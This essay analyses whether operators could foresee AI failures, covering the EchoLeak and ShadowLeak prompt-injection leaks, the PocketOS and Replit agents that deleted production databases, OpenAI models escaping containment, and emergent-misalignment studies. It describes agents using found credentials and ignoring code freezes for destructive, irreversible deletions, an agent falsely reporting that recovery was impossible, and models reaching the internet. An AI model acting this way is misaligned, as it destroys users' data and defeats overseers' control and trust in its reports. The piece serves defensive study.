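An operator who knew that a model can't reliably tell data from instructions could have predicted that a stranger's email might change what Copilot does without any break-in, and that a classifier probably wouldn't catch every such email. But the operator couldn't have predicted from this alone what damage would follow or how often an attack would work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites an older benchmark in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded in about one case in four.

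*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* disputes the usual picture of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. During a long task, an agent sometimes has to change its plans because of something it reads, such as a message that an approval has arrived or expired. An agent that ignored all such information would be much less useful. On this view, the operator also has to ask whether a particular sender should be able to influence a particular action.

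A map of data flows shows what damage is possible. For EchoLeak, it looks like this:

stranger's email → employee's mailbox → model's context, with internal documents → answer → employee's browser → approved Microsoft service → attacker's server

Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An administrator could easily have seen that Copilot had the first two. The third is harder to spot. Many people diagramming the system would draw an arrow from the answer to the employee and stop there, because reading an answer doesn't seem like sending anything. To draw the rest, they would have to know that browsers fetch images automatically and that an approved service forwards requests.

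Even with a good diagram of a system, people can miss an attack if they don't know what a language model may do with the text it receives. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They used three published methods to look for threats in a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Each method combines a data-flow diagram with a catalogue of threats to look for. Two methods flagged prompt injection at all four AI-assisted steps. The third used an equivalent diagram but missed prompt injection because its catalogue didn't include it.

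None of the three flagged improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks. EchoLeak got the data out this way. All three flagged the risk that sensitive information might leak, but largely because an attacker might infer it from the model's responses. A team using one of the better methods could therefore have foreseen that an email might steer the model and still have missed that an image in the model's answer could leak data.

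The researchers applied the methods themselves, so the study doesn't show how well the company's developers would have done. Seven developers read the results and answered a survey. One wrote that prompt injection "was a real eye-opener", although their system was built to process emails from outside the company.

To foresee EchoLeak, an operator needed to know that outside text can act as an instruction, and needed a map showing where the answer went beyond the employee's screen. The operator didn't need to know anything about the weights. This fits Kieras and Bovair's finding that knowing how the parts of their control panel were connected was enough.

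### Could anyone have known in advance?

The map is much easier to draw now than it was in 2024, but there had been a clear warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability that a researcher discovered in the same product in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that case, too, an email led Copilot to retrieve sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link. The main difference was that the user had to click the link. An operator who knew of this case could reasonably have predicted that someone would find another way to make Copilot leak data by email, even without knowing which Microsoft service would forward the request.

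Ravia presents EchoLeak as something newer, an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that a precise name helps people build precise defences, as naming the stack overflow (one way of overrunning a program's memory) helped engineers protect against it. Willison replies that the pattern had already appeared in a dozen products and doesn't need its own term. The earlier Copilot flaw is evidence for Willison's account of the history. Still, Ravia's term suggests the useful rule that an email from outside shouldn't be able to determine what happens to internal documents.

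Willison's trifecta is of limited use for forecasting attacks because it applies to so many useful assistants. An operator who calls all of them vulnerable may well be right about most, but can't tell which one an attacker will exploit next, or when. The trifecta is more useful for deciding which capabilities to remove. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and private files is much less dangerous if it can't send anything out.

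According to Ravia, administrators at Microsoft's customers had no setting that could have prevented the attack. If they had foreseen it, they could at most have limited which files Copilot could read.

### The fix and the cases that followed

Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link, as well as embedded images, from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Excluding those messages addresses the problem more directly but makes Copilot less useful, since they often contain information that employees need.

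In July, Microsoft (2025) set out its general approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Like David C, the company tries both to block injections and to limit the damage from any that get through. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

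However, a deterministic defence guarantees protection only against the attacks it covers. Microsoft writes that after an outside researcher reported an earlier leak through images, it blocked the technique and looked for variants. EchoLeak also sent data out through an image, using a notation that Copilot's filter didn't recognise.

Similar flaws soon turned up in other companies' products. In June 2025, the month of Aim's disclosure, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), hidden text in an email could make the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and send it out by visiting a web address. The flaw was fixed in early August, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims. *The Promptware Kill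 Chain* (2026) cites a December report by the security company Noma on GeminiJack, a zero-click flaw in Google's Gemini that leaked data from Gmail, Calendar and Docs.

ShadowLeak also shows why operators can't assume that data will leak the way it did in EchoLeak, through the employee's browser. In ShadowLeak, the agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the leak might not appear in the browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. A security team that had learned to watch for strange image requests would have missed it.

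Vendors seem to have learned to expect injections, but they are still finding out one product at a time how data can leak. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) concludes that the available defences reduce the risk but are not a general solution. It is hard to tell whether such attacks are becoming less likely to succeed, because researchers publish the flaws they find but seldom their failed attempts.

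Prompt injection also happens outside research. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When someone clicks one, the hidden text is meant to make their assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. No data has to leave, so a map of leaks would miss this, and an operator who expects prompt injection to mean theft would not think to look for it.

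## An AI agent that deleted a company's database

EchoLeak required an attacker, but an AI agent can do serious damage without one. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and the database held the live data they depended on.

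The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote it during the emergency, little more than a day after the deletion, and blamed Cursor, which makes the coding tool, and Railway, which hosted the data. Crane had already contacted lawyers. Railway confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, a member of its staff. Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) a few days after Crane's account, and its reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or from Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.6 powered the agent.

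### Nine seconds

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. According to Crane, it happened like this:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, which means that a password or key was not the one the system expected. It set about fixing this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers.
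3. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's software accepted the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data.
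5. The backups of that volume disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The request identified the volume only by a code and didn't mention staging or production. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's software treated it like any request from an engineer's command line or an automated script, because the token was valid.

### What PocketOS lost and got back

Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered its data, mainly because they describe different days. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. In the meantime, PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation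 emails.

By Monday, 27 April, Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware reports that the restoration was apparently complete. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of incidents, still lists "significant data loss", which was true over the weekend but is misleading as a description of the final outcome. Even after a full recovery, PocketOS would still have had to combine Friday's data with whatever its customers had entered since.

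The accounts of the backups also conflict less than they seem to. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups, and Crane evidently didn't know about these. So Crane was right that PocketOS could no longer use its own backups, but Railway still had another copy.

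### Wrong about the model, wrong about the infrastructure

The table lists what the people responsible seem to have believed at each step. Crane and Cooper stated some of these beliefs. Others, such as the belief that the agent would ask first, are inferences from how PocketOS had set up its tools.

| Step | What people believed | What was true | Belief about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in staging | Mistakes there would stay there | The agent could reach production if it found the right token | Infrastructure |
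| Credential mismatch | The agent would stop and ask before doing anything drastic | It tried to fix the problem by itself | Model |
| Written safety rules | The rules would restrain the agent | The agent deleted the volume anyway | Model |
| Token | It was for managing web domains | It gave access to everything in the account | Infrastructure |
| Request to delete | Cooper: this "1000% shouldn't be possible" | Railway's software deleted the volume at once | Infrastructure |
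| Backups | They would survive the loss of the data | The customer's own backups went with the volume | Infrastructure |
| Recovery | Crane feared that Railway had no other copy | Railway had one at another site | Infrastructure |

All of this comes from statements made after the event. Nobody asked Crane in March what the agent would do with a stray token, so the table can't show how confident anyone was beforehand.

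The beliefs about the model came partly from advertising. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy a production environment, and Cursor stressed human approval for privileged operations in its advice to users. PocketOS had also written safety rules for the project and was using what Crane considered the best model on sale, so Crane rejects the objection that the company should have used a better one. After the incident, Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". An IBM developer had made the same point to Lee and colleagues about the rules in an agent's prompt.

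One of the rules also had a gap. As the agent later quoted it, the rule prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume on Railway is not a git command. A human colleague would probably have understood that the rule applied even more strongly to a production database. Relying on a model to infer the same thing means predicting how it will behave, and PocketOS apparently didn't test that prediction.

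Crane lists several earlier cases, including one from December 2025 in which an agent in Cursor deleted files and ended processes even though the user had told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Crane presents the cases as evidence against Cursor, but they are also evidence that an operator could have foreseen such behaviour. Crane doesn't say how many of these cases PocketOS knew about beforehand.

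The best-known warning was the Replit deletion of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform, according to a press report reposted under the title *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database. Lemkin had expected it to obey, and in posts reported by The Stack he asked how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders". But he had also written that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes", according to a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. He therefore knew that the agent broke this kind of rule but didn't foresee how much damage it could do. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that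 such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent, Fortune (2025) reported. Nine months later, PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but the token let its agent bypass the separation.

### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the differences in scope obvious.

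A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The scopes Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. If PocketOS used the token to manage the web domains of its live service, even a narrower one would have needed access to production, and it could probably have deleted the production volume too. Crane asked for tokens that allow only certain operations, such as changing domains, which would have prevented the deletion.

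People who had learned Railway through its dashboard also had reason to be surprised, because a volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while deletion through the programming interface was immediate. Pilots had a similar problem with the 737's flight computer, where a change on one page didn't always carry over to another. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

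### Did anyone need to predict the agent?

On one reading of the incident, nobody needed to predict the model, because the permissions alone determined the damage. The same request from a careless employee or a faulty script would have deleted the same data. With a token that could only change domains, the data would have been safe whatever the agent did, and with a delay on deletions, PocketOS could have had it back in minutes. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, took this view in Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*: the agent "guessed wrong with root access". Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point similarly argued in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that an agent needs its own account with as few privileges as possible. (Most of the experts in both articles work for companies that sell security products, and some of them recommended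 the kind of product their company sells.)

A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, a destructive mistake would cost $50,000, and replacing a broad token with a narrow one costs $500. Replacing the token is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake within a year is above 1%, or about one in 100,000 per task. Testing whether the agent is safer than that would take about 300,000 trials without a mistake, and even then the company could be only about 95% confident. It should therefore narrow the token without trying to forecast how often the agent will misbehave.

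On the other reading, the permissions were so wide because nobody expected an agent to behave this way. Crane's explanation only partly supports this. Crane wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete production volumes. By that account, knowing what the token could do would have been enough to prevent the deletion, even if PocketOS had still trusted the agent.

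The evidence is stronger for Railway. Abdelwahab writes that the programming interface rested on assumptions from a time when mostly engineers used the platform, and that a person running a command "knows why they're running it". Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours in the dashboard, which people use, but not in the interface that programs use. This suggests that the company had planned for accidental deletions by people but not by programs. A conventional script uses the token its author gives it and doesn't look for another when something fails.

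The first reading is right about what determined the damage, and the second helps explain why nobody had limited it. People failed to make the crude prediction that an agent that runs into an obstacle may use any credential it can find to get past it. Operators can act on this prediction without knowing a probability or anything about the model's weights, but they need to think of it before they decide which files the agent can read.

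John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Alger that PocketOS had consciously taken a high risk by putting an agent in charge of a production database. But according to Crane, PocketOS gave the agent a task in staging and didn't know that it could reach production. If so, the company didn't consciously take that risk.

### When the limits are not where people think

PocketOS had tried to limit the damage. It had a staging environment, a token meant for a minor purpose and backups, but it was wrong about the protection each gave. Limiting damage therefore also requires predictions, but about ordinary software, which is much easier to test than a model. PocketOS could have created an empty volume, backed it up and tried to delete it with the domain token. Within a few minutes, this test would have shown that the token could delete volumes and what happened to their backups.

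A limit may also cover only one kind of damage. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted the contents of a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. A reply explained that PocketOS's agent had deleted an entire volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for such events, but the customer had run a command inside the database, which left the volume in place. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect against an agent that empties the tables inside one, and an agent that maintains a database may need permission to empty tables.

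Backups can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a developer lost a database in July 2026 after Claude Opus 5 confused the production environment with a test environment, and that the backups saved only part of the data.

Monitoring would have been too slow to prevent the deletion at PocketOS. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told Alger that the agent's behaviour should have set off an alert, but that "alerting is not prevention". After an incident with its own agents in July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its staff within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). If the staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run. That may be fast enough to stop an agent that misbehaves for hours, but not to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

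OpenAI's next incident shows that an operator can expect trouble and still be wrong about what its systems will allow. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access during a training run and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, had assumed that the model had no way to reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through, the company admitted in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was its second pause in three months. The first followed the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced better containment in August, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses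 training a second time* (2026). OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that a model might try to get out, whereas PocketOS seems not to have considered what its agent might do with a stray token, yet both misjudged what their systems would allow. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

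In OpenAI's case, it is also harder to separate beliefs about the model from beliefs about the infrastructure. A token grants the same access whoever uses it, but a barrier that stopped last year's model may not stop one that is better at finding gaps, even if nobody has changed the barrier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives a related reason why it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power: each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. OpenAI had met this problem in July, when a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

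### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent began its reply with a rule against guessing and said it had broken that rule. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had acted without anyone asking it to. Crane called the reply a written confession and treated it as the agent's own admission.

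The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. The model generated the reply from its context, which probably included the safety rules, a record of the deletion and a question from an unhappy user. It would likely answer that question with a list of broken rules whether or not the rules influenced the deletion. A human confession is stronger evidence, partly because people remember some of their reasons and usually have something to lose by admitting fault. It's doubtful that either applies to the agent.

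At least three explanations fit the events. The model may have mistaken the volume for part of staging. It may not have distinguished between staging and production at all, which Abdelwahab considers common among agents. Or it may have treated the rule about git commands as irrelevant to a request to Railway. An operator trying to prevent another deletion would want to know which explanation is correct. A clear "production" label on the volume might have stopped the agent in the first case but perhaps not in the second. A more broadly worded rule might have helped in the third.

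The reply fits the first explanation best, but an operator could test all three without asking the agent anything. The operator would set up a copy of the system with worthless data, run the same task many times with and without the label or the broader rule, and count the deletions. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes such a test.

Security experts who commented on the incident in Alger's article disagreed about the agent's state. Carignan said the agent had intentionally disregarded its instructions. Ori Abargil of Noma Security thought it might not have realised it had caused damage until someone asked. Varadarajan thought it had guessed wrong. The confession evidently didn't settle the question even for people who took it seriously. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* recommended treating some details with caution because they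 came from the chatbot.

Research gives another reason for doubt. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that even this text doesn't always reflect what drives the model, as Fortune noted in its report on OpenAI's monitoring. An explanation that a model writes only after a user has complained seems even less reliable. (A later section covers experiments on whether models' explanations help people predict them.)

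Agents also apologise readily. The one in Antipov's report said the database was destroyed and took the blame. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026 and then apologised. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated what it had done 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. People often describe their mistakes this way, and a model trained on their writing can do so without having been in anything like a panic.

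Parts of such an account can still be useful if someone checks them. The agent's records should show whether it opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The records are a better source for these facts than the agent's own summary.

Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried anyway, and "the rollback did work", according to a post that LatestLY reproduced. If he had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

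## Guessing where a language model will fail from what it got right

Jason Lemkin repeatedly saw Replit's agent ignore code freezes but did not foresee that it would delete his database. Many operators learn about a model the same way, by watching it handle some tasks and guessing how it will handle others.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is a study of how people make these guesses. After seeing a model get one question right or wrong, a person updates their belief about whether it will get another right. The researchers call the rule for this update the human generalization function. For example, someone who sees a model answer college physics questions correctly may expect it to do elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

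### One answer, one guess

The researchers recruited people online and gave each 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered the other and could change their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law to keeping track of football players who swap positions. The researchers collected 18,972 examples in total.

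In a pilot with random pairs, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer had been correct. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

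People are more likely to change their estimate of what a model can do after it fails than after it succeeds. In BERT's predictions, the average chance of a changed estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly changes people's view of whether the model can do advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

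Some of these guesses would be wrong for a real model. Participants who saw that an unnamed model had worked out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, got the first question right and the second wrong. It also kept track of the players in one football puzzle but failed a second puzzle with almost the same wording. A person who can solve the first puzzle can usually solve the second, so participants had good reason to expect the same of a model.

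### How a more capable model can score worse

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's actual answers. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's belief that it will. The number α sets how much the model's errors count. Someone who loses α times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so a perfect match scores 1.

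| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

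The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At 99%, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, from a sample of 500 question pairs. The beliefs in this calculation are also BERT's estimates, not taken directly from people. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. On average, people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 slightly higher. GPT-4's errors may therefore be a little harder to predict, but it makes fewer of them, and the table doesn't show that it would do more harm in total.

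### A worked example

A better model can still do more harm in total. Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some others too. Vafa and colleagues prove that for almost any such pair, people could choose questions in a way that makes the better model perform worse. In their example, one model can only do arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may also trust it with single-variable ones, which it can't solve.

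Something similar could happen in a security team. Suppose a team has 300 tasks a month and is replacing an old AI assistant with a new one. Each correct result from the assistant saves an hour of work, and the team makes no errors on the tasks it does itself.

| Task (100 of each) | Old assistant correct | New assistant correct | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log searches | 98 | 99 | 2 hours |
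| Malware analyses | 10 | 95 | 2 hours |
| Firewall changes | 40 | 70 | 20 hours |
| Average accuracy | 49% | 88% | |

The team tries each assistant on a few log searches and malware analyses. The old assistant fails at malware analysis, so the team uses it only for log searches. This saves the team 98 hours a month, but it loses 4 to the assistant's two errors, for a net gain of 94.

The new assistant does well at the first two tasks. People find analysing malware harder than changing a firewall rule, so the team gives the assistant the firewall changes as well. It now saves 264 hours a month, but the team loses 12 hours to its six errors on the first two tasks and 600 to its 30 wrong firewall changes. Although the new assistant is better than the old one at every task, the team loses 348 hours a month overall.

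If the team kept the firewall changes for itself, it would gain 182 hours from the new assistant, nearly twice as much as from the old one. When each wrong firewall change loses the team 20 hours, it should hand those changes over only if it expects at least 95% of them (20/21) to be right. If a wrong change lost it less than about 5 hours, the team would do better with the new assistant even while trusting it too much.

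### Newer models and agents

All the models in that comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and current models would get most of its questions right. Later studies suggest that people still find it hard to judge what an AI system can do, though the studies differ on why.

In lab experiments for *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people judge AI by what is difficult for humans. People read too much into a failure on an easy task or a success on a hard one, which can lead them to reject a tool that is good overall. In the worked example, the same habit made the team trust the new assistant too much. People also tend to assume that an AI that is good at one task will be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected this even after seeing evidence against it.

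In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same habit with a generative tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for a correct diagram.

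Participants bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and hard diagrams (25 cents) did not differ significantly, although errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more.

The bids after one error and after five differed by only 6 cents. Someone who expected to succeed as often as the demonstration did would value a try at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. But participants had to write their own descriptions, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

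With agents, people also have to predict how the system will interpret a request. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of first-time users, some participants thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and they felt trapped. Most participants still finished their tasks, which were deliberately simple, and more practice might have corrected the misunderstanding.

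Operators can't reliably predict how an agent will do by asking it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate their chances of completing a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

### Did experts see emergent misalignment coming?

Researchers who train language models know far more about them than survey participants do. Emergent misalignment is one test of whether these researchers also predict the models' behaviour better. It occurs when training a model on a narrow bad task changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

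In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning clearly at odds with human values, compared with none from the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%.

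The effect depended on details that an operator could easily overlook. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the examples imply matters more than the code itself.

The researchers found the effect by accident. According to Betley, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When the team asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low ratings, so the team checked.

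Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The respondents saw a long list of possible outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, who supervised the project, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

This is a good design, because the respondents couldn't adjust their memories to fit an outcome they already knew. But Evans's summary gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings, so readers can't tell how surprised they were or how much they disagreed. Ratings of surprise also aren't probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from them. The survey may have made the task easier than real foresight, since the respondents only had to recognise a plausible outcome in a list, while an operator has to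 think of it first.

Once the results were public, many people said they had expected them. Evans answered one of them by pointing to the survey. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee found it "very surprising" that insecure code led to hostility towards people. Another called the observation original in the first round of review, but argued in the second that it wasn't surprising, because earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. The researchers replied that refusing harmful requests is different from giving harmful answers to harmless ones. They write in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour.

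The experts therefore probably did badly on this question, though no one asked non-experts the same question for comparison. It is also a single case that became famous because it was surprising. Experts may well have predicted hundreds of less surprising training results correctly.

### How far the result itself generalises

Someone who read about GPT-4o in 2025 might have concluded that training on insecure code would cause emergent misalignment in any language model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random starting points. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the version trained on insecure code gave significantly worse completions of 240 unfinished sentences than the version trained on secure code. One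 such sentence was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), showed the effect in both runs. Three more showed it in only one. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

But an operator who concluded from the coding results that small models are safe to train on anything would also be wrong. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 gave significantly worse answers. Some of that is expected because their test included questions about safety and harm, which are close to the training task. Betley and colleagues also cite work that found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

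Predictions about the remedy also failed to generalize. Betley and colleagues tracked a Qwen model during training and concluded that stopping earlier was unlikely to prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually did in the coding experiments. In five of the seven runs where the problem appeared, they could stop before it did and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They could never do this with the medical advice.

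An irrelevant feature of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and it stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, retraining on risky advice could misalign the model again.

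A single overall rate can also obscure which kinds of bad behaviour a model shows. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models after training on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ considerably in what they did. A defender who knows only that a model misbehaves in 10% of answers therefore can't tell whether to prepare for lies or for dangerous instructions.

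This matters to security teams that train models themselves, for example on attack code to test their defences. They should test the trained model on questions unrelated to coding, and test again if they repeat the training. The control experiments also suggest including the reason for each request in the training examples.

### Learning a system by watching it

Most defenders don't train models, so they have to learn how a system behaves by watching it work. Their predictions are safest for tasks like the ones they have already seen. An administrator who has watched a patching agent install 200 ordinary updates has a fair idea of how it will install the next one, as long as the vendor hasn't changed the model. The administrator has much less basis for predicting what the agent will do when an update request also mentions the firewall logs.

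Recent models may be easier to learn to predict in some respects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief from its answers to questions about probabilities, then used that belief to predict the model's decisions. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in highly capable models' choices, and much less for weaker models. But they came from a statistical model fitted to systematically varied questions. An analyst who reads whatever alerts come in has a less orderly sample and would probably do worse.

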